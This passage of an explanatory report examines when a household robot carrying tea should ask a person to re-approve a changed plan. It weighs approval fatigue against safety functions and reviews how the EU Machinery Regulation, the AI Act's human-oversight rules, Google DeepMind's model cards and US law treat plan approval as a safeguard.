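|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper misses, and the policy tries with the other arm | Continue | Continue | Continue while both arms stay within the limits |
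| A vase blocks the mug, and the robot moves it | Continue | Ask if the planner adds a step; continue if the policy pushes the vase aside | Ask, because the vase is not a permitted contact |
| The shelf is full, and the planner chooses the side table | Continue if the goal was tea within reach; ask if it was the mug on the shelf | Ask | Ask, because the table is not a permitted contact |
| The sitter stands up beside the shelf | Continue | Continue | Continue if a permitted path remains; otherwise set the mug down and ask |
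| A toddler comes in, and the shelf is low | Continue | Continue | Continue |

Under the steps view, whether moving the vase voids the approval depends on which model made the robot move it, which doesn't matter to the vase's owner. Under the effects view, the robot has to ask again in both cases, but it can ask in time only if it predicts that it will touch the vase.

When the sitter stands up, the goal and steps views let the robot continue with a plan that someone approved for a seated person. Under the effects view, the clearance moves with the sitter's head. If a safe path remains, the approver's reason still holds and the robot doesn't need to ask. If the approver had listed "the sitter will stay seated" as an assumption, the robot would have to ask anyway. That assumption is probably too broad, and one about keeping the tea away from the sitter would cause fewer needless questions.

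All three views miss the toddler. An assumption that no child is in the room would catch this event, as long as a camera could see the door. Bounded effects and a few stated assumptions therefore seem the best basis for approval. Together they handle all five events, though no list of assumptions will be complete.

### Missed changes and repeated questions

A robot that asks about every change may get less careful answers, because people stop reading questions that rarely matter. In the interviews by Felder and colleagues, six of the ten practitioners described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The researchers also cite a study over time in which people exposed to more code from agents approved more of it and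 commented less. Better code could explain part of that trend. None of this evidence comes from people living with a robot.

A robot could easily ask for approval too often. *DiMuRe* (2026) describes a robot recovery system that calls its final planner at most once per task, but that call can run for up to 32 rounds. If each round needed approval and each answer took ten seconds, a person could spend more than five minutes approving the recovery of one failed task.

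The alternative is to let people watch and step in when they choose, but *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that this requires constant monitoring and accurate predictions of what the robot will do next. Someone who asked a robot to carry the tea presumably wanted to be free to do something else, and constant monitoring would make that difficult.

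A simple calculation shows how asking less can catch more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot makes 20 changes in a day and one of them matters. If it asks about all 20 and the person reads a quarter of the questions properly, they have a 25% chance of catching the important one. Now suppose that software passes on only three changes, that these include the important one 80% of the time, and that the person reads 90% of such questions. The chance of catching it is:

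0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

In this example, the selective system does better than asking about everything only if its selection includes the important change more than about 28% of the time. Developers therefore need to measure how often it leaves out an important change.

How often the robot asks should also depend on what could go wrong. Fourteen of the 16 developers in the Waypoint study said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, and one preferred the faster standard mode for small bug fixes. A household could let the robot rearrange cushions without asking but require it to ask before changing where it puts hot tea.

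When a question is necessary, its wording affects whether the person notices the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action that will follow, and the combined effect of that action and earlier ones. The system should check again if the details of the action change after the review. The prompt "Plan updated. Continue?" leaves out all three pieces of information. When the shelf is full, a better prompt would be: "You approved the shelf and said to keep the tea away from children. The shelf is full. The side table is free, but the toddler can reach it. Put the tea there?"

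## Do standards and law accept plan approval as a safeguard?

Even a well-worded question about the side table protects the toddler only if the person reads it and answers sensibly. Engineers who certify machinery don't normally rely on that. They put the main protection into parts of the machine whose reliability they can measure, and manufacturers are expected to do the same under European law. An approved plan still has legal uses, mainly as a start command and a way to inform people, but it doesn't let a manufacturer leave out other protection.

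### Safety functions and human judgement

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Examples include a circuit that stops the arm when someone comes too close and a filter that caps the arm's speed near the sitter.

People rely on such functions without watching them, so engineers need to know how often they fail. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, rates them from level a to level e, largely by the average chance of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. Designers typically reach it with duplicate circuits and automatic self-checks,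 and verify it by calculation and by deliberately causing faults to check that the machine still stops.

In an approval system, the software that keeps the robot still until someone confirms could meet this standard, because a tester could rate it by trying thousands of times to start the robot without a confirmation. The person's judgement is too variable to rate this way, since it depends on who is answering, the hour and how many questions they have already answered that day.

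Suppose, with invented figures, that someone approves one plan an hour and misses one dangerous plan in 100. To let through only one dangerous plan in a million hours, the planner could produce one in every 10,000 plans at most:

1 plan per hour × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 per million hours

Most of the protection would then come from the planner. The calculation also covers only dangers a person can read in the plan, so it leaves out the quick swing past the sitter's face.

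The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to first remove hazards through design, then add protective measures, and then inform users about any remaining risk. An approval screen that relies on the reader to notice a danger is closest to the last step. The regulation also requires that foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations, and approving a plan without reading it is an easily foreseeable error. Even an emergency stop button may only back up other safeguards, and designers must avoid monitoring that requires long concentration.

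Approval can still help a manufacturer meet other requirements in the regulation:

- A machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control, and a tapped "yes" could be that control. In automatic mode, though, a machine may start or change its operating conditions by itself if this creates no hazard.
- If one control can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. A "yes" button that can start any chore fits this description well.
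- Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must tell its operators, in terms they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

The person in the chair may not be an operator. The regulation has a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone in the danger zone. The operator must be able to check that the zone is empty, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is in it. If neither is possible, a warning signal must give people time to leave. These rules suit a machine that people can stay clear of, such as a saw, better than a robot that has to approach a seated person to bring them tea.

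### The duty to stay within a task and movement space

The regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, which might include a robot with Wi-Fi sold only for homes. The regulation would more clearly cover a similar robot built for hotels.

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III deals with control systems. It adds three duties for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

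1. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
2. The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its safety software, and these records must last for one year.
3. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.

The duty to stay within a movement space is much closer to approving motion limits than to approving steps. A filter can enforce a keep-out zone around the sitter's head and lap, but "Put the mug on the shelf" describes a task without defining a space. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A household could therefore ask for more clearance around the sitter's head, but it couldn't reduce it to a dangerous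 level by approving a smaller figure. The ban would also apply to a policy that retrains itself between attempts, as in FAR, if the new version could be dangerous.

The records exist only to help a manufacturer show a national authority that the machine complies. They would probably show when a filter slowed the arm, but not necessarily which plan the person approved or which motion the policy proposed. A separate log of safety software versions and interventions must cover five years. A household would need its own record to check later what it had agreed to.

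The regulation doesn't specify how someone should be able to correct the machine. Editing the plan on a screen would be a weak way to correct policies like those that kept reaching for the ketchup after the instruction changed to the milk.

Other parts of section 1.2.1 apply whether or not a machine is self-evolving. For example, errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and the machine must not drop what it is holding.

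### Is a frozen policy "self-evolving"?

Many learned policies stop learning before the robot is sold, and their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed until the next update. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and its readers disagree about whether the term covers policies with fixed weights.

In ordinary English, a system that can't change itself doesn't evolve. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, partly support this reading. They exclude software from mandatory outside assessment if it can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions.

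Intertek (2025) favours a broader reading, in which a system counts as self-evolving if it was trained before deployment and designed to adapt its behaviour using what it learned. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But the recitals also list dependence on data, opacity and autonomy among the reasons self-evolving safety systems need outside assessment, and a frozen VLA model has all three. It also does far more than execute a few programmed functions, so it doesn't fit the exclusion neatly.

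The answer determines whether the three extra duties apply. It also affects who assesses the robot, but only if machine learning performs a safety function. A policy that only carries the mug, above a conventional filter, wouldn't need outside assessment on this ground. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to choose the obstacle that its filter avoids. A product built that way would have a learned model inside a safety function, and under the broad reading an independent assessor would have to examine it. Manufacturers can assess a conventional safety controller themselves if they follow approved European standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

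In September 2025, four industry associations, CECE, CECIMO, EGMF and FEM, complained about this uncertainty in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). They wanted outside assessment of AI systems to start at least 24 months after official guidance had settled the meaning. The European trade union confederation ETUC opposed any delay. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, an updated industry paper in March 2026 dropped the AI request without explanation and kept only the cybersecurity request.

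Neither request has changed the regulation's starting date of 20 January 2027, which EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirmed after the EU amended the regulation in July. Manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the old directive and the new regulation, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The European Commission has released draft chapters of its guide, but IBF Solutions warns that their content may still change.

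A cautious manufacturer would probably treat a frozen policy as self-evolving. Keeping the arm within a defined space and recording what the safety software did are sensible precautions whether or not the policy counts as self-evolving.

### A modified machine and a revised plan

The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change to a machine already on the market or in use is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

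- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The change can be digital. A business that makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including the assessment.

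| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The planner chooses the side table because the shelf is full | No, because the machine is the same |
| The manufacturer sends out a policy update that it planned before the sale | No, but the original risk assessment must cover such updates |
| A hotel retrains the policy to carry boiling water, and the robot needs a new person sensor connected to its safety controls | Probably, if the manufacturer hadn't planned for it |
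| The hotel's retraining makes the arm faster and riskier, but requires no new protection | No, under the wording of the definition |
| A householder makes the first hotel's change for personal use | Perhaps, but the householder doesn't become the manufacturer |

Replanning is part of the machine's intended use, so it counts as normal operation. The manufacturer should have considered in advance what kinds of plan the robot might produce, and the robot must stay within its task and movement space whichever plan it follows. This part of the law doesn't cover whether the person who agreed to the shelf has also agreed to the side table.

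### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible while the system is in use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override or disregard its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much.

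Approving a plan gives a person one chance to reject the planner's output before the robot moves. It provides no monitoring during the motion and no way to stop the robot. A "safe state" for the mug would have to mean more than a motionless arm, because an arm that stops with the mug tilted can keep pouring tea.

But Article 14 won't apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI start on the same date for products that remain directly under the act, and on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists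 separately.

Even then, a robot policy will be high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment and the AI is a safety component or the product itself. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one that is meant to reduce risks or whose failure would endanger people or property. Under the recitals, systems meant only for automation or convenience do not count as having a safety purpose. A policy that carries mugs is mostly a convenience, but it might still be a safety component because its failure could scald someone.

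From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, manufacturers will therefore have the Machinery Regulation's general duties but no direct equivalent of Article 14. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe this as leaving safeguards in limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record explaining why. Their concern about the delay is reasonable, though the Machinery Regulation's recording duty might cover such a brake if its software counts as self-evolving. EUROGIP points out that the lawmakers aimed to reorganise the obligations, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until European standards for AI in machinery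 appear.

### What Google DeepMind advises

In its card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, Google DeepMind recommends placing a reasoning model above the policy to handle what the company calls semantic safety, such as whether a request makes sense. It also recommends that, below the policy, deployers supplement low-level controllers with functional safety mechanisms designed for the particular robot. These mechanisms are the kind of rated functions that machinery standards describe. The company evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, so its tests don't cover the risks of a robot that drives or walks to the shelf.

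But the card for the reasoning model ER 2 prohibits safety-critical uses, such as healthcare and transport, and Google DeepMind asks users to use discretion before deploying the model in commercial or public settings. The model recommended for the upper layer therefore can't serve as a safety function, and the protection people depend on has to come from layers below the policy. Neither card lists a person's approval of the plan as a recommended layer.

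### What US rules require

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, and no general federal rule appears to require a robot to show a plan or get it approved. For workplace robots, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration relies mostly on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The US version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary, but an employer that ignores the standard may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

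The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve household products before sale. Companies must promptly report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, so the system often acts only after something has gone wrong.

An injured sitter could also sue the manufacturer under state law. US courts generally don't accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design, and they probably wouldn't accept an approval screen either. The sitter might never have seen the screen, and the person who saw it would have read only "put the mug on the shelf".
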